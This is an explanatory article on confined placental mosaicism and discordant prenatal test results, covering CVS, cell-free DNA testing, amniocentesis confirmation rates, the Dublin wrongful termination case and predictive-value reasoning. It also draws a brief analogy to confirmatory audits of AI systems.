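# Discordant Placental Results and AI Audits: When Should a First Check Trigger an Independent Second Sample?

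## Why can a placental sample misrepresent the fetus?

Chorionic villus sampling (CVS) is a biopsy of the placenta that doctors use in early pregnancy to infer which chromosomes the fetus has. The inference is usually correct because the placenta and fetus grow from the same fertilised egg, but it sometimes fails. According to *Placental mosaicism in prenatal diagnosis* (Döttelmayer and Fauth, 2026), laboratories find a mixture of cells with different chromosomes in about 2% of samples. In most of those pregnancies, the abnormal cells exist only in the placenta. A mixed result therefore usually leads to a second test, amniocentesis, on cells from the fluid around the fetus.

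### Chromosomes and the tests that read them

Human cells normally contain 46 chromosomes, in 23 pairs. A cell with three copies of a chromosome instead of two has a trisomy, and a cell with only one copy has a monosomy. MedlinePlus, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives Down's syndrome (trisomy 21) and Turner syndrome (a single X chromosome) as examples. Prenatal screening programmes also look for trisomy 18 (Edwards' syndrome) and trisomy 13 (Patau's syndrome). Sometimes only some of the cells carry the change. Mosaicism means that one conceptus (everything that grows from the fertilised egg, including the placenta) has two or more cell lines with different chromosomes.

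The cell-free DNA test, often called NIPT (non-invasive prenatal testing), needs only a sample of the mother's blood. Clinics generally perform it at or after 10 weeks of pregnancy, according to *Fetal Aneuploidy*, a review for American family doctors. The placenta releases fragments of DNA into the mother's bloodstream, and the laboratory measures whether more of them than expected come from chromosome 21, 18 or 13. According to Grati (2014), in *Chromosomal Mosaicism in Human Feto-Placental Development*, over 99% of the fragments labelled "fetal" come from dying cells in the outer layers of the placenta, so the label is an error.

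CVS usually takes place between 11 and 14 weeks. The doctor passes a needle through the abdomen, or small forceps through the cervix, and removes a little placental tissue. In amniocentesis, usually done between 15 and 20 weeks, the doctor uses a needle to draw off some of the fluid around the fetus. That fluid contains cells from the amnion (the membrane around the fluid) and from the fetus's skin, gut, airways and urinary tract. According to Grati, the cells that grow best in the laboratory seem to come from a layer of the amnion, so this sample is also slightly indirect, though that layer may reflect the embryo fairly closely.

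*Screening in pregnancy*, the official leaflet for parents in England (updated in March 2026), puts the miscarriage rate at about 1 in 200 for both CVS and amniocentesis. Up to 6 women in 100 need a second procedure because the first gives no result. A woman who has CVS at 11 weeks and then needs amniocentesis must also wait about four weeks before she can have it.

### Two tissues in one biopsy

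Doctors first diagnosed a fetal chromosome abnormality from placental villi, the tiny finger-like projections that CVS collects, in 1983. Grati writes that the general assumption at the time was that the placenta had the same chromosomes as the fetus. That same year, Dagmar Kalousek and Fred Dill described an exception. *Genetic variation in placental insufficiency* (Wang, Fernandez-Boyano and Robinson, 2022) recounts that they studied two pregnancies with unexplained poor fetal growth and found trisomic cells in the placenta but only normal cells in the fetus. Geneticists now use "confined placental mosaicism" for mosaicism that appears in the placenta but not in the fetus, and "true fetal mosaicism" for cases where amniocentesis finds the same abnormality as the placental sample.

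Experience with CVS soon turned up more mismatches, especially where the laboratory had examined only one of the two tissues in a villus. The outer layer of a villus is the trophoblast. The inner core, the mesenchyme, contains fetal blood vessels and is more closely related to the fetus. A laboratory can examine each with its own preparation:

- Direct preparation, or short-term culture, catches trophoblast cells that are already dividing.
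- Long-term culture grows cells from the mesenchyme.

If both preparations show the same chromosomes and neither shows a mixture, geneticists take the result to be that of the fetus.

Grati studied 52,673 samples from one Italian laboratory that had used both preparations throughout. Short-term culture alone would have missed a fetal abnormality in about 1 in 1,000 samples, because the abnormal cells were in the core and the fetus but not in the trophoblast. The figure for long-term culture alone was about 1 in 2,200, allowing for cultures taken over by the mother's cells. With both preparations, the rate of missed abnormalities falls below 1 in 40,000.

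Many laboratories now extract DNA from whole villi and analyse it directly, which is faster than growing cells. But whole villi contain both trophoblast and core, with more trophoblast, so the laboratory cannot tell which layer an abnormality came from unless it also cultures some of the sample.

### How placenta and fetus come to differ

*Preimplantation chromosomal mosaics, chimaeras and confined placental mosaicism* (West and Everett, 2022) describes how the placenta and fetus begin to separate within days of fertilisation. The egg divides three times to make eight cells, which pack together and then form a hollow ball, the blastocyst. The outer cells of the ball become the trophoblast. A clump of cells inside it, the inner cell mass, then splits into the epiblast, from which the fetus develops, and the primitive endoderm. The core of the villi seems to have a mixed origin, with its earliest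 cells probably coming from the primitive endoderm and later ones from the epiblast. The core therefore separates from the fetal line later than the trophoblast does, which makes it the better guide to the fetus.

If few cells in the early embryo form the fetus and many form the placenta, an early error is probably more likely to affect the placenta. Textbook accounts sometimes say that only 3 of the 64 cells in an early blastocyst form the fetus, but Grati warns that this number comes from experiments on mouse embryos and that nobody should present it as a firm fact about humans.

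One kind of error occurs during cell division after a normal conception. Before a cell divides, it copies each chromosome, and each daughter cell should get one of the two copies. If the two copies fail to separate, one daughter cell ends up with three of that chromosome and the other with one. The cell with one usually dies, unless the chromosome is a sex chromosome. The cell with three (a trisomic cell) may survive and multiply alongside normal cells. If all its descendants end up in the trophoblast, the placenta has a trisomy that the fetus never had.

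In the other route, the conceptus is trisomic from the start, usually because the egg brought an extra chromosome, and a cell later loses one of the three copies when it divides. Geneticists call this trisomy rescue. A rescue before the trophoblast and the inner cell mass separate can leave a mixture of normal and trisomic cells in both placenta and fetus, whereas a later one may leave trisomic cells in only one of them. If they remain only in the placenta, the placental sample shows a trisomy that the fetus no longer has.

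Rescue can leave a cell with two copies of the chromosome from the same parent, which is called uniparental disomy. If the cell loses one of its three copies at random, this happens in a third of cases. Uniparental disomy of a few chromosomes causes disease of its own, and because the chromosome count is normal, finding it takes a separate test.

In a case that Döttelmayer and Fauth report, trisomic cells were distributed so unevenly that no single sample would have accurately represented the rest of the pregnancy. The fetus had a heart defect, and DNA from whole villi appeared to show trisomy 16 in every cell. Only about 20% of the cells cultured from the villus core were trisomic, though selection during culture may have shifted that number. After the couple ended the pregnancy, pathologists sampled four fetal tissues and found the trisomy in about 35% of heart cells but not in the skin,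 liver or brain. Comparison with the parents' DNA showed that the villus core had lost one of the mother's copies of chromosome 16, while the fetal tissue had lost the father's copy, so the rescue must have happened twice, independently.

It is still unclear why abnormal cells so often persist in the placenta but vanish from the fetus. West and Everett think that competition between cells, with trisomic ones dying or dividing more slowly, probably plays a major role. Some badly affected embryos also die, some cells correct themselves, and embryos may allocate abnormal cells preferentially to the placenta. The prevalence of mosaicism falls from about 2% of CVS samples to 0.25% of second-trimester amniocentesis samples and 0.02% of live births. Estimates for embryos before implantation range from 15% to over 90%, mostly because mosaicism is hard to measure at that stage.

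### The three types of confined placental mosaicism

Geneticists classify confined placental mosaicism by which layer contains the abnormal cells. The counts in the table come from Grati, whose series included 773 confined cases with a follow-up amniocentesis.

| Type | Trophoblast (short-term culture) | Mesenchyme (long-term culture) | Amniotic fluid cells | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
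| I | Abnormal | Normal | Normal | 308 |
| II | Normal | Abnormal | Normal | 375 |
| III | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal | 90 |

It is not settled whether type I or type II is more common. West and Everett compare two series. In the smaller, with 73 mosaic samples, type I made up 53% and type II 21%. In the larger, with 1,001 samples, the shares were 36% and 41%. The larger series deserves more weight. Type III is the least common in both.

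The type suggests the cause and determines which tests can give a wrong result. Types I and II probably arise mostly from a division error in a normal conceptus. In type III, the abnormal cells are in both layers, so they almost certainly existed before the layers separated, most likely because a fertilized egg was trisomic and some of its cells later lost the extra chromosome. The placental DNA in a cell-free DNA test comes only from the trophoblast, so types I and III can cause a false positive, but type II cannot.

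### Three meanings of "discordant"

Clinicians and researchers use the word "discordant" for conflicts of several kinds, and it helps to keep them apart.

A single placental sample can give conflicting results. Some cells in a culture may be trisomic and others normal, or short-term culture may show a trisomy that long-term culture does not. This kind of mosaic result usually prompts amniocentesis.

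Two tests can disagree, as when a cell-free DNA test points to trisomy 18 and amniocentesis finds normal chromosomes. Mosaicism is only one possible explanation. Grati also lists a twin that died early in the pregnancy, an abnormality in the mother's chromosomes, cancer in the mother, and too little placental DNA in the blood sample.

Finally, a result may conflict with the ultrasound scan. In England, a rapid CVS result comes back in about three days. If it shows one of the three trisomies but the scan shows nothing relevant, the laboratory may need to culture tissue from the original sample, which takes about two weeks but involves no new needle. Doctors advise a woman who is considering ending the pregnancy to wait for this further result. PHE Screening's *CVS and amniocentesis leaflet updated and published in HTML* (2020) explains that waiting reduces the chance that she decides on the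 basis of placental DNA that differs from her baby's. Doctors go on to offer amniocentesis in only a very small number of cases.

A scan can also show an abnormality that the villi do not explain. Döttelmayer and Fauth describe a 32-year-old woman whose scan showed a greatly thickened fluid layer (7.6 mm) at the back of the fetal neck, a warning sign for chromosome abnormalities. Both cultures of her villi showed an extra X chromosome in every cell but no other abnormality, and the extra X could not explain the scan. She and her partner ended the pregnancy because of the scan. Fetal skin was then found to have trisomy 21 in about 60% of its cells, which the full laboratory work-up of the villi had missed entirely. Such cases are extremely rare.

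### False alarms, misses and prior probability

Mosaicism produces both false positives, where the test is positive but the fetus does not have the condition, and false negatives, where the test is negative but the fetus does have it. From the same Italian samples, Grati estimated that mosaicism alone would cause a false positive on a cell-free DNA test in about 1 in 1,100 normal pregnancies and a false negative in about 1 in 61 abnormal ones, counting all the chromosomes these tests cover.

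The chance that a woman's positive result is correct is called the positive predictive value. It can't be worked out from those rates alone because it also depends heavily on the prior probability, which is how likely the condition was before the test. For trisomy 21 and the cell-free DNA test, the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG, 2019) gives a prior probability of 1 in 1,160 at age 21 and a positive predictive value of 49%. At 30 the figures are 1 in 700 and 61%, and at 40 they are 1 in 86 and 93%.

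The test is equally good at every age. Suppose that it detects 99% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 0.09% of unaffected ones, values that reproduce the society's figures. For a prior probability *p*, the predictive value is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0009(1 − *p*)).

Among 116,000 women aged 21, about 100 have an affected pregnancy. The test detects 99 of them and wrongly flags about 104 of the other 115,900 women, so 99 of 203 positive results, or 49%, are correct. Among 116,000 women aged 40, about 1,349 have an affected pregnancy, and the test detects 1,335 of them. The number of false positives hardly changes, at 103, so 93% of positive results are correct.

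A negative result, by contrast, becomes less reliable as a woman's starting chance rises. With the same assumed test, it would be wrong about once in 116,000 for a woman who started at 1 in 1,160, and about once in 100 for a woman who started at 1 in 2. *Your choices after a higher chance screening result*, the English leaflet for women whose first screening test put them at higher risk, states that at least 90% of positive results for Down's syndrome in this group are correct, but that false negatives are more common among women whose first result was very high.

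The English rule on rapid CVS results makes sense because a relevant scan finding raises the prior probability that the fetus is affected, and a scan without one lowers it. The same laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence when the scan shows no such finding, and is worth checking before anyone acts on it.

### The same problem in an AI audit

An audit of a deployed AI system also uses a small part to infer something about the whole. The auditor uses a rule to score the system's outputs on a sample of inputs, then makes a claim about all use, such as that a customer-service chatbot gives wrong refund advice in fewer than 1% of conversations. Suppose a small first check gives a discordant result, such as an error rate far above what earlier tests had found. The auditor could act on it at once, or could first order a confirmatory audit, which is a second evaluation on an independent sample,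 with a plan fixed before anyone sees its data. A sample is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the first. Doctors mostly choose the second test when a placental result is mosaic, and they have decades of follow-up data on how often it changes the answer. Does their reasoning also hold for software, and if so, which first results should trigger a second sample?

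## How often does amniocentesis confirm a mosaic placental result, and what does a normal result settle?

Amniocentesis confirms the abnormality in about one in eight pregnancies with a mosaic placental result. The best single source is Grati's analysis of 52,673 samples from an Italian laboratory. The laboratory found mosaicism in 1,136 of them, and 886 of those pregnancies have amniocentesis results. Amniocentesis confirmed the abnormality in 113 (12.8%) and found normal chromosomes in the other 773. Grati gives the share of mosaic samples as 1.81%, but 1,136 out of 52,673 is 2.16%.

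The remaining 250 pregnancies have no second result and could raise or lower the figure. Some women may have skipped amniocentesis because the placental abnormality was a type that almost never reaches the fetus. Others may have ended the pregnancy after a worrying scan. The overall share would be 10% if none of the 250 fetuses had the abnormality and 32% if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. Döttelmayer and Fauth also arrive at about 13% from several series, but part of that evidence also came from Grati's group.

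An average risk of one in eight is not much use to an individual woman, because her own risk could be anywhere from almost zero to about three in four.

### The layer and the chromosome set the odds

The risk depends partly on where in the villi the abnormal cells are. These are Grati's counts:

| Abnormal cells in the placental sample | Confirmed at amniocentesis | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trophoblast only | 14 of 322 | 4.3% |
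| Mesenchyme only | 51 of 426 | 12.0% |
| – some mesenchyme cells abnormal | 35 of 370 | 9.5% |
| – all mesenchyme cells abnormal | 16 of 56 | 28.6% |
| Both layers | 48 of 138 | 34.8% |
| – all mesenchyme cells, some trophoblast cells | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |

The order fits the embryology, since the mesenchyme is more closely related in development to the fetus. The bottom row is based on only 13 pregnancies, and its 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 95%.

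The proportion of abnormal cells can matter more than the chromosome. When trisomy 18 was present only in the mesenchyme, amniocentesis confirmed it in 5 of 6 pregnancies if every mesenchyme cell was trisomic, but in only 1 of 25 if some cells were normal. *Placental Mosaicism for Autosomal Trisomies* (Thomsen, Lund and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a follow-up of 528 Danish pregnancies with a mosaic trisomy of a chromosome other than X or Y (an autosomal trisomy). On average, 55% of the placental cells were abnormal when the fetus was affected, compared with 28% when it was not.

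The other big influence is which chromosome is involved:

| Abnormality | Grati (Italy) | Thomsen and colleagues (Denmark) | Pooled by Döttelmayer and Fauth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trisomy 7 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 55 | – |
| Trisomy 13 | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 6 of 84 (7.1%) |
| Trisomy 16 | 2 of 17 (11.8%) | 8 of 59 (13.6%) | 10 of 92 (10.9%) |
| Trisomy 18 | 8 of 46 (17.4%) | 8 of 58 (13.8%) | 22 of 144 (15.3%) |
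| Trisomy 21 | 16 of 51 (31.4%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 50 of 123 (40.7%) |
| All autosomal trisomies | 33 of 475 (6.9%) | 69 of 528 (13.1%) | 153 of 1,587 (9.6%) |
| Extra or missing X or Y | 43 of 136 (31.6%) | – | 74 of 279 (26.5%) |

The pooled column is not a third, separate body of evidence, because it includes the Danish cases and a later count by Grati's group.

Trisomies 2 and 7 were the most common mosaic trisomies in the Italian series, with 64 followed-up cases each, and amniocentesis confirmed none of them. According to Döttelmayer and Fauth, these two mostly start with a division error after a normal conception, while trisomies 13, 18 and 21 more often start with a trisomic egg. Even with no confirmed case among the 119 Italian and Danish trisomy 7 pregnancies, the true confirmation rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

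A placental result can also be wrong when it is not mosaic. Grati describes two pregnancies, one with trisomy 22 and one with four copies of every chromosome, in which every examined cell from both placental layers was abnormal but the fetus was normal. The pregnancies' survival past the first trimester should have raised suspicion, because they would rarely have lasted that long if the fetus had the same chromosomes. Grati therefore recommends amniocentesis in such cases.

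The Danish rate for autosomal trisomies is nearly double the Italian one, and the gap is too large to be chance. It is probably due in part to differences in which women had CVS. In Denmark, 9% of mosaic results involved the fetus before 2004, when the country introduced a screening test that combines blood markers with a scan, and 15% did afterwards. With screening, women are referred for CVS when something already looks unusual, so more of the fetuses are affected and a mosaic result more often involves the fetus. This is the effect of prior probability again, though the before-and-after comparison is fairly weak evidence (the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.0 to 2.8).

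Laboratory methods also affect how much mosaicism is found. *Prevalence of mosaicism in uncultured chorionic villus samples*, another Danish study, reported mosaicism in 93 of 2,288 samples (4.1%), about twice the Italian share. The laboratories used microarrays, which measure the amount of DNA from each stretch of chromosome. A laboratory that detects more mosaicism, including changes too small to see under a microscope, should not assume that older confirmation rates apply to all of it.

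### From the biopsy to the second result

If a woman has CVS at exactly 12 weeks, the rapid result arrives about three days later and the result from cultured cells at about 14 weeks. If the scan shows nothing relevant, the English advice is to wait for the second result before ending a pregnancy. If the culture shows a mixture of normal and abnormal cells, a counsellor explains that the abnormality is probably only in the placenta, and a specialist does a detailed scan. An abnormal scan makes fetal involvement more likely, but Döttelmayer and Fauth stress that a normal scan, though reassuring, does not exclude it. The woman can have amniocentesis at 15 weeks, with a rapid result a few days later and, if the laboratory cultures the cells, a fuller one at about 17 weeks, five weeks after the CVS.

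Doctors can't safely shorten the wait by doing amniocentesis earlier. The International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG, 2016) bases its 15-week minimum mainly on a randomised trial of 4,374 women. In that trial, 7.6% of women who had amniocentesis at 11 or 12 weeks lost the pregnancy, compared with 5.9% of those who had it at 15 or 16 weeks. Club foot was also more common after the early procedure (1.3% against 0.1%).

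Some hospitals don't offer amniocentesis after every mosaic result. The Bordeaux centre described in *Confined placental mosaicism revisited* (Toutain, Goutte-Gattat and colleagues, 2018) offers it when a baby could be born alive with the abnormality, as with trisomies 8, 9, 13, 18 and 21, and when trisomy 14 or 15 makes it necessary to check which parent the chromosomes came from. For trisomies 2, 7 and several others, doctors there tell women with a normal scan that the risk is very low, and do amniocentesis only if the women remain anxious.

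The confirmation rates for trisomies 2 and 7 support this policy. The policy is harder to defend for trisomy 16, which Bordeaux puts in the reassuring group even though its pooled confirmation rate is 10.9%. The normal scan that Bordeaux requires must lower that figure somewhat, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Women often act on the second result. *Detection and Clinical Significance of Chromosomal Mosaicism in Prenatal Diagnosis* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shenzhen hospital where doctors attributed mosaicism to the fetus in 70 women whose pregnancy outcomes were known. Forty of them ended the pregnancy, including all 12 with a diagnosis of mosaic trisomy 21 or 13. Yet the prognosis after a confirmed result is often unclear, because no test before birth can show how the abnormal cells are spread across the organs. The Shenzhen team did not follow up the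 children who were born, so its data don't show how often mosaicism in the amniotic fluid led to illness.

### What the second needle costs

The newest meta-analysis suggests that amniocentesis causes fewer miscarriages than the 1 in 200 (0.5%) that parents in England read about. *Risk of miscarriage following amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling* (Salomon, Sotiriadis and colleagues, 2019) pooled 12 controlled studies covering 63,723 amniocenteses. Miscarriage followed 0.91% of the procedures and occurred in 0.58% of comparison pregnancies. The weighted difference was 0.30 percentage points.

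Even that estimate may be too high, because many women have amniocentesis after screening suggests a problem, and pregnancies with chromosome abnormalities miscarry more often anyway. When Salomon and colleagues kept only the studies whose comparison groups had a similar risk of chromosome abnormality, the difference fell to 0.12%, with a confidence interval from −0.05% to 0.30%, which includes zero added risk.

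Other evidence is less reassuring. ISUOG cites a 1986 Danish trial that randomised 4,606 low-risk women and found pregnancy losses of 1.7% with amniocentesis and 0.7% without. Random assignment is a strength, but ultrasound guidance has improved a great deal since then. *The Association Between Amniocentesis and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes* (2026) compared women who had amniocentesis with women who had a cell-free DNA test for similar reasons, and found that miscarriage was more common after amniocentesis. The analysis adjusted for the mother's age and number of previous births, but the groups may well have differed in other ways. The meta-analysis deserves more weight than either study, and one to three extra miscarriages per thousand procedures seems a fair working estimate. However, most of its studies concerned women tested because of their age or a screening result, so the estimate may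 not apply exactly to amniocentesis after CVS.

The benefit of amniocentesis depends on which trisomy the placental test found. If 1,000 women with mosaic trisomy 21 in the placenta have amniocentesis, it will confirm the trisomy in about 407 of them and cause one to three miscarriages. If 1,000 women with mosaic trisomy 7 in the placenta have it, it will cause as many miscarriages, but probably no more than 25 of the fetuses will be affected, and possibly none.

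### What a normal result leaves open

The English leaflet *Screening in pregnancy* describes amniocentesis results as "a true reflection of the baby's DNA", which is a reasonable summary for most parents but slightly too strong after a mosaic placental result. *Prenatal Ultrasound Findings and Chromosomal Outcomes of Pregnancies with Mosaic Embryo Transfer* reports that guidelines require doctors to warn women who received a mosaic embryo in fertility treatment about what amniocentesis can miss.

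A laboratory may simply examine too few cells. If a fraction *f* of the cells in the fluid is abnormal and a technician examines *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing no abnormal cell is

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 10% of cells are abnormal, the chance of seeing none in a sample of 20 is 12%. But one abnormal cell isn't enough for a diagnosis, because Grati treats a single abnormal cell in amniotic fluid as a probable artefact of the culture. The chance of seeing fewer than two is 39% for 20 cells and about 1 in 3,000 for 100. The Shenzhen laboratory examines at least 20 cells and up to 100 when it suspects mosaicism, and a mosaic CVS is good reason to suspect it. These figures assume that cells are drawn at random, which is not quite true, since normal and abnormal cells may grow at different speeds in culture.

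The test method also makes a large difference. Among mosaic cases that the Shenzhen laboratory had identified under the microscope, a microarray gave a normal result in 7 of 70, and a rapid DNA test (QF-PCR) gave one in 28 of 67. The rapid test checks only chromosomes 13, 18, 21, X and Y, so some of those misses were inevitable, but at least 16 of the 28 involved chromosomes that it does check, including a case in which 57% of the cells had trisomy 21. Pei and colleagues therefore recommend confirming mosaicism with a second technique. Döttelmayer and Fauth suggest fluorescent probes for the chromosome in question, because they let a laboratory check many uncultured cells quickly.

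Testing more cells or using better methods does not help if the abnormal cells never enter the amniotic fluid, which receives no cells from the brain or heart. Döttelmayer and Fauth report a trisomy 16 pregnancy in which, of four fetal tissues examined, only the heart contained trisomic cells. If the couple had chosen amniocentesis, it might well have given a normal chromosome count.

A normal count also does not rule out uniparental disomy (both copies of a chromosome from one parent). Grati's laboratory tested for it in 243 pregnancies whose placental result raised the possibility and found 6 cases (2.5%), five of them in pregnancies it classed as confined placental mosaicism. The risk was concentrated in a few chromosomes: 2 of 10 pregnancies with trisomy 14, 1 of 24 with trisomy 15 and 3 of 17 with trisomy 16. Grati also combined several series for trisomy 2 and found no cases in 116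 pregnancies.

Inheriting both copies of chromosome 15 from the mother causes Prader-Willi syndrome, with obesity and intellectual disability, and inheriting both from the father causes Angelman syndrome. The laboratory can easily check for this by testing DNA from the amniotic fluid it already has. Döttelmayer and Fauth advise offering the test after a mosaic trisomy of chromosome 6, 7, 11, 14, 15 or 20. In both of Grati's trisomy 14 cases, the only warning was a small share of trisomic cells in the trophoblast, which a laboratory that cultured only the mesenchyme would have missed.

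### How small is the remaining risk?

The size of the remaining risk depends on how likely the fetus was to be affected and on how often amniocentesis misses an affected fetus. If *p* is the risk before amniocentesis and *m* is the miss rate, and if amniocentesis never finds an abnormality that isn't there, the risk after a normal result is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Of 1,000 women with an average mosaic result, 128 have an affected fetus. If amniocentesis misses 5% of affected fetuses, it misses about 6 of these and gives a normal result to the 872 unaffected pregnancies, so about 0.7% of the normal results are wrong. Of 1,000 women whose placental result shows mosaic trisomy 21, 407 have an affected fetus. At the same miss rate, amniocentesis misses about 20 of these and correctly gives a normal result to the other 593, so 3.3% of the normal results are wrong. The risk remaining after a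 normal result is therefore more than four times as high for mosaic trisomy 21 as for an average mosaic result.

The 5% is an assumption, and the confirmation rates can't provide a better estimate. Grati uses "fetal confirmation" to mean confirmation by amniocentesis. If a fetus has abnormal cells in its brain but none in the fluid, the pregnancy is classed as confined placental mosaicism, and the normal amniocentesis result counts as correct. The published rates therefore measure agreement between two tests. If amniocentesis misses 5% of affected fetuses, an observed rate of 12.8% means that 13.5% were affected, and if it misses 20%, 16% were affected. Amniocentesis can also give false positives. Trisomy 7 in amniotic fluid, for example, is often an artefact of cell culture.

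Checking the accuracy of amniocentesis requires other evidence, such as tissue from the fetus or child, and there is little of it. Grati mentions an estimate by other researchers that about 10% of apparently confined cases may involve hidden fetal mosaicism, which might or might not have an effect. The most direct data cover only chromosome 8. *Trisomy 8 mosaicism in the placenta* (Thomsen, Lund and colleagues, 2021) combined 37 Danish cases with 60 from the literature. The fetus was affected in 18 of the 97. Doctors had judged 70 of the pregnancies to be confined cases before birth, but 8 of those (11.4%) later proved to involve the fetus. With a 5% miss rate, the formula would have predicted about 1%.

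This is probably a worst case, because most of these cases came from publications, and doctors are more likely to publish a case if the outcome surprised them. Doctors may also have based some of the 70 judgements on something other than amniocentesis. But even if the true rate is half as high, a 5% miss rate is too optimistic for trisomy 8, and there is no good reason to assume that one miss rate fits every chromosome.

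Doctors could keep testing by taking blood from the umbilical cord, which is possible from 18 weeks. ISUOG lists mosaicism in the amniotic fluid as one of the most common reasons for the procedure, which causes the loss of about 1% to 2% of pregnancies. For a woman whose remaining risk is 0.7%, it is more likely to end a healthy pregnancy than to find an affected fetus. It makes more sense when the amniocentesis result is ambiguous.

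### When the abnormality stays in the placenta

A normal amniocentesis result describes the fetus's chromosomes, but the placenta still contains abnormal cells, and the fetus will depend on it for another five months.

The effect of confined placental mosaicism on the pregnancy seems to depend on its type. Toutain and colleagues compared 36 confined cases with 93 pregnancies in which the placental chromosomes were normal. When the abnormality was in both layers (type III), 14 of 19 babies were small for their gestational age and 10 of 18 were born before 37 weeks. When it was only in the mesenchyme (type II), 2 of 11 babies were small, similar to the 17% in the comparison group. Adding cases from the team's earlier study gave similar results, with 76% of babies small in type III and 16% in type II.

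The type III figures probably overstate the danger. About two-thirds of those women had CVS because of an abnormal first-trimester screening test. That test measures a protein called PAPP-A, which tends to be low when the placenta works poorly, so the screening had already selected pregnancies with placentas that worked poorly.

Outcomes were milder in the much larger Danish registry. Among confined cases of all types, 14% of babies were small, 15% were born early, and 22% of pregnancies had some adverse outcome. By contrast, Contemporary OB/GYN's *Confined placental mosaicism and pregnancy* summarises a literature review in which 71.7% of cases had restricted growth. That review covered 328 fetuses described in 70 articles, and 100 of the cases involved chromosome 16. Because it overrepresents bad outcomes and trisomy 16, the registry is the better guide to the average patient, although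 studies that define "small" differently will get different percentages from the same babies.

Trisomy 16 carries the highest risk of complications, including restricted growth, premature birth and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure), according to Döttelmayer and Fauth. Trisomy 16 usually begins in the egg, so the abnormal cells are often in both placental layers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the chromosome from the effect of the type of mosaicism. Chromosome 16 can't explain every adverse outcome, since the Danish team also found them with many other trisomies.

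Uniparental disomy may also contribute. According to *Approach to the Patient With Suspected Silver-Russell Syndrome*, children with two maternal copies of chromosome 16 may grow poorly and have heart defects, but researchers don't know whether the cause is the disomy, hidden trisomic cells or the damaged placenta.

Most children seem to do well later. Grati cites a study in which children born after confined placental mosaicism matched a comparison group in health, development and behaviour, and grew only slightly more slowly after birth. Döttelmayer and Fauth cite a study of trisomy 16 mosaicism in which more than 80% of the school-aged children had developed well and attended mainstream classes. That study included pregnancies with an affected fetus.

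Doctors can watch for the complications during the rest of the pregnancy by measuring the baby's growth and the mother's blood pressure. The PAPP-A level from early screening helps show who most needs this monitoring. In the Danish cases confined to the placenta, women whose babies were later small typically had levels 0.23 times the normal median, compared with 0.47 times in pregnancies that went well.

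## When is a second test independent of the first?

Amniocentesis is useful after a mosaic placental result because its errors mostly have different causes from those of placental tests. A trisomy confined to the placenta can make any test on placental tissue misleading about the fetus, but it rarely affects the cells in the amniotic fluid. A second placental test would often find the same trisomy, and doctors would learn little about the fetus from the agreement.

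Two tests can share a weakness even when they use different samples and methods, as the cell-free DNA test and the rapid CVS test do. Both mainly test material from the trophoblast, so a trisomy confined to that layer can make both positive when the fetus is normal.

### The Dublin case

In 2019 a couple in Dublin ended a pregnancy after a cell-free DNA test and CVS agreed. According to The Irish Times' *Couple wrongly advised of fatal foetal abnormality settle case and seek meeting*, the woman had a normal scan at 12 weeks, on 21 February. A week later her cell-free DNA test came back positive for trisomy 18, a condition few babies survive for long. A second scan was also normal. She then had CVS, and a laboratory in Glasgow detected trisomy 18 with a rapid test. On 11 March her consultant told her the pregnancy was not viable, and she had a termination three days later.

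The laboratory was still growing cells from the same biopsy. It phoned the hospital with the final result on 26 March, Clifford reported in the Irish Examiner. All 30 cells it had examined were normal. (If 10% of the cultured cells had been trisomic, a random sample of 30 would have missed them only about 4% of the time.) A German laboratory later tested DNA from the umbilical cord and found normal male chromosomes. The couple's lawyers attributed the conflicting results to confined placental mosaicism.

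The couple sued the National Maternity Hospital, five consultants who ran a private clinic, and the Glasgow laboratory. RTÉ's *Couple settle High Court actions in wrongful termination case* reports that all of them admitted liability. The parties settled in the High Court in June 2021, and the defendants agreed to tell the health minister in writing that the fetal DNA was most likely that of "a chromosomally normal baby boy", although they could not completely rule out mosaicism without testing a second type of cell.

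Clifford reports that, according to the couple, the woman asked whether the second normal scan cast doubt on the blood test, and staff told her it did not because a DNA test was more accurate. The couple also understood that the rapid CVS result was definitive and that the final result could only reveal an additional problem. If that is what staff told them, it was a serious mistake, because the scans, though less precise than the DNA tests, were the only evidence from the fetus itself.

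When the case became public, the hospital defended its approach and described this as the first such case in over 1,200 (The Irish Times, *Single diagnostic test is standard practice, says National Maternity Hospital*). Most of the 1,200 women presumably had either a normal result or an abnormal scan, so we can learn little from the count about women with a positive rapid result and a normal scan.

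International and English guidance already advised more caution, though Irish hospitals did not have to follow it. Since 2016, ISUOG had recommended that doctors confirm an abnormal rapid result with cultured cells, or have matching ultrasound findings, before making decisions about the pregnancy. Either kind of evidence can reveal an error that comes from the trophoblast. Six months before the Dublin termination, PHE Screening's *National fetal anomaly screening guidance updated* (2018) announced a recommendation that doctors in England wait for the culture result.

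*PCR vs karyotype for CVS and amniocentesis* (Finnegan, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six years of tests at one fetal medicine unit, including 506 CVS procedures. The rapid and full results conflicted in seven CVS cases, each time because the rapid test had missed an abnormality. The team had no case like the one in Dublin but still advised waiting for the full result when the scan is normal. That seems right, since the wait is short and a mistaken termination can't be reversed.

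### How much does a second positive add?

The value of a second result is easiest to calculate with odds. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. To update the odds after a test result, multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the test's sensitivity (the chance of a positive if the fetus is affected) divided by its false-positive rate (the chance of a positive if the fetus is unaffected).

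Multiplying by the likelihood ratios of two tests in turn is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent. Two positive results, *A* and *B*, are conditionally independent if

P(*A* and *B* | affected) = P(*A* | affected) × P(*B* | affected),

and the same equation holds for unaffected pregnancies. In words, once we know whether the fetus is affected, the first result gives no further help in predicting the second. This does not mean that the results are unrelated across all pregnancies. Two good tests will usually agree because both respond to the condition of the fetus. The trouble comes when they also agree for some other reason, and this applies as much to tests of an AI system as to tests in pregnancy.

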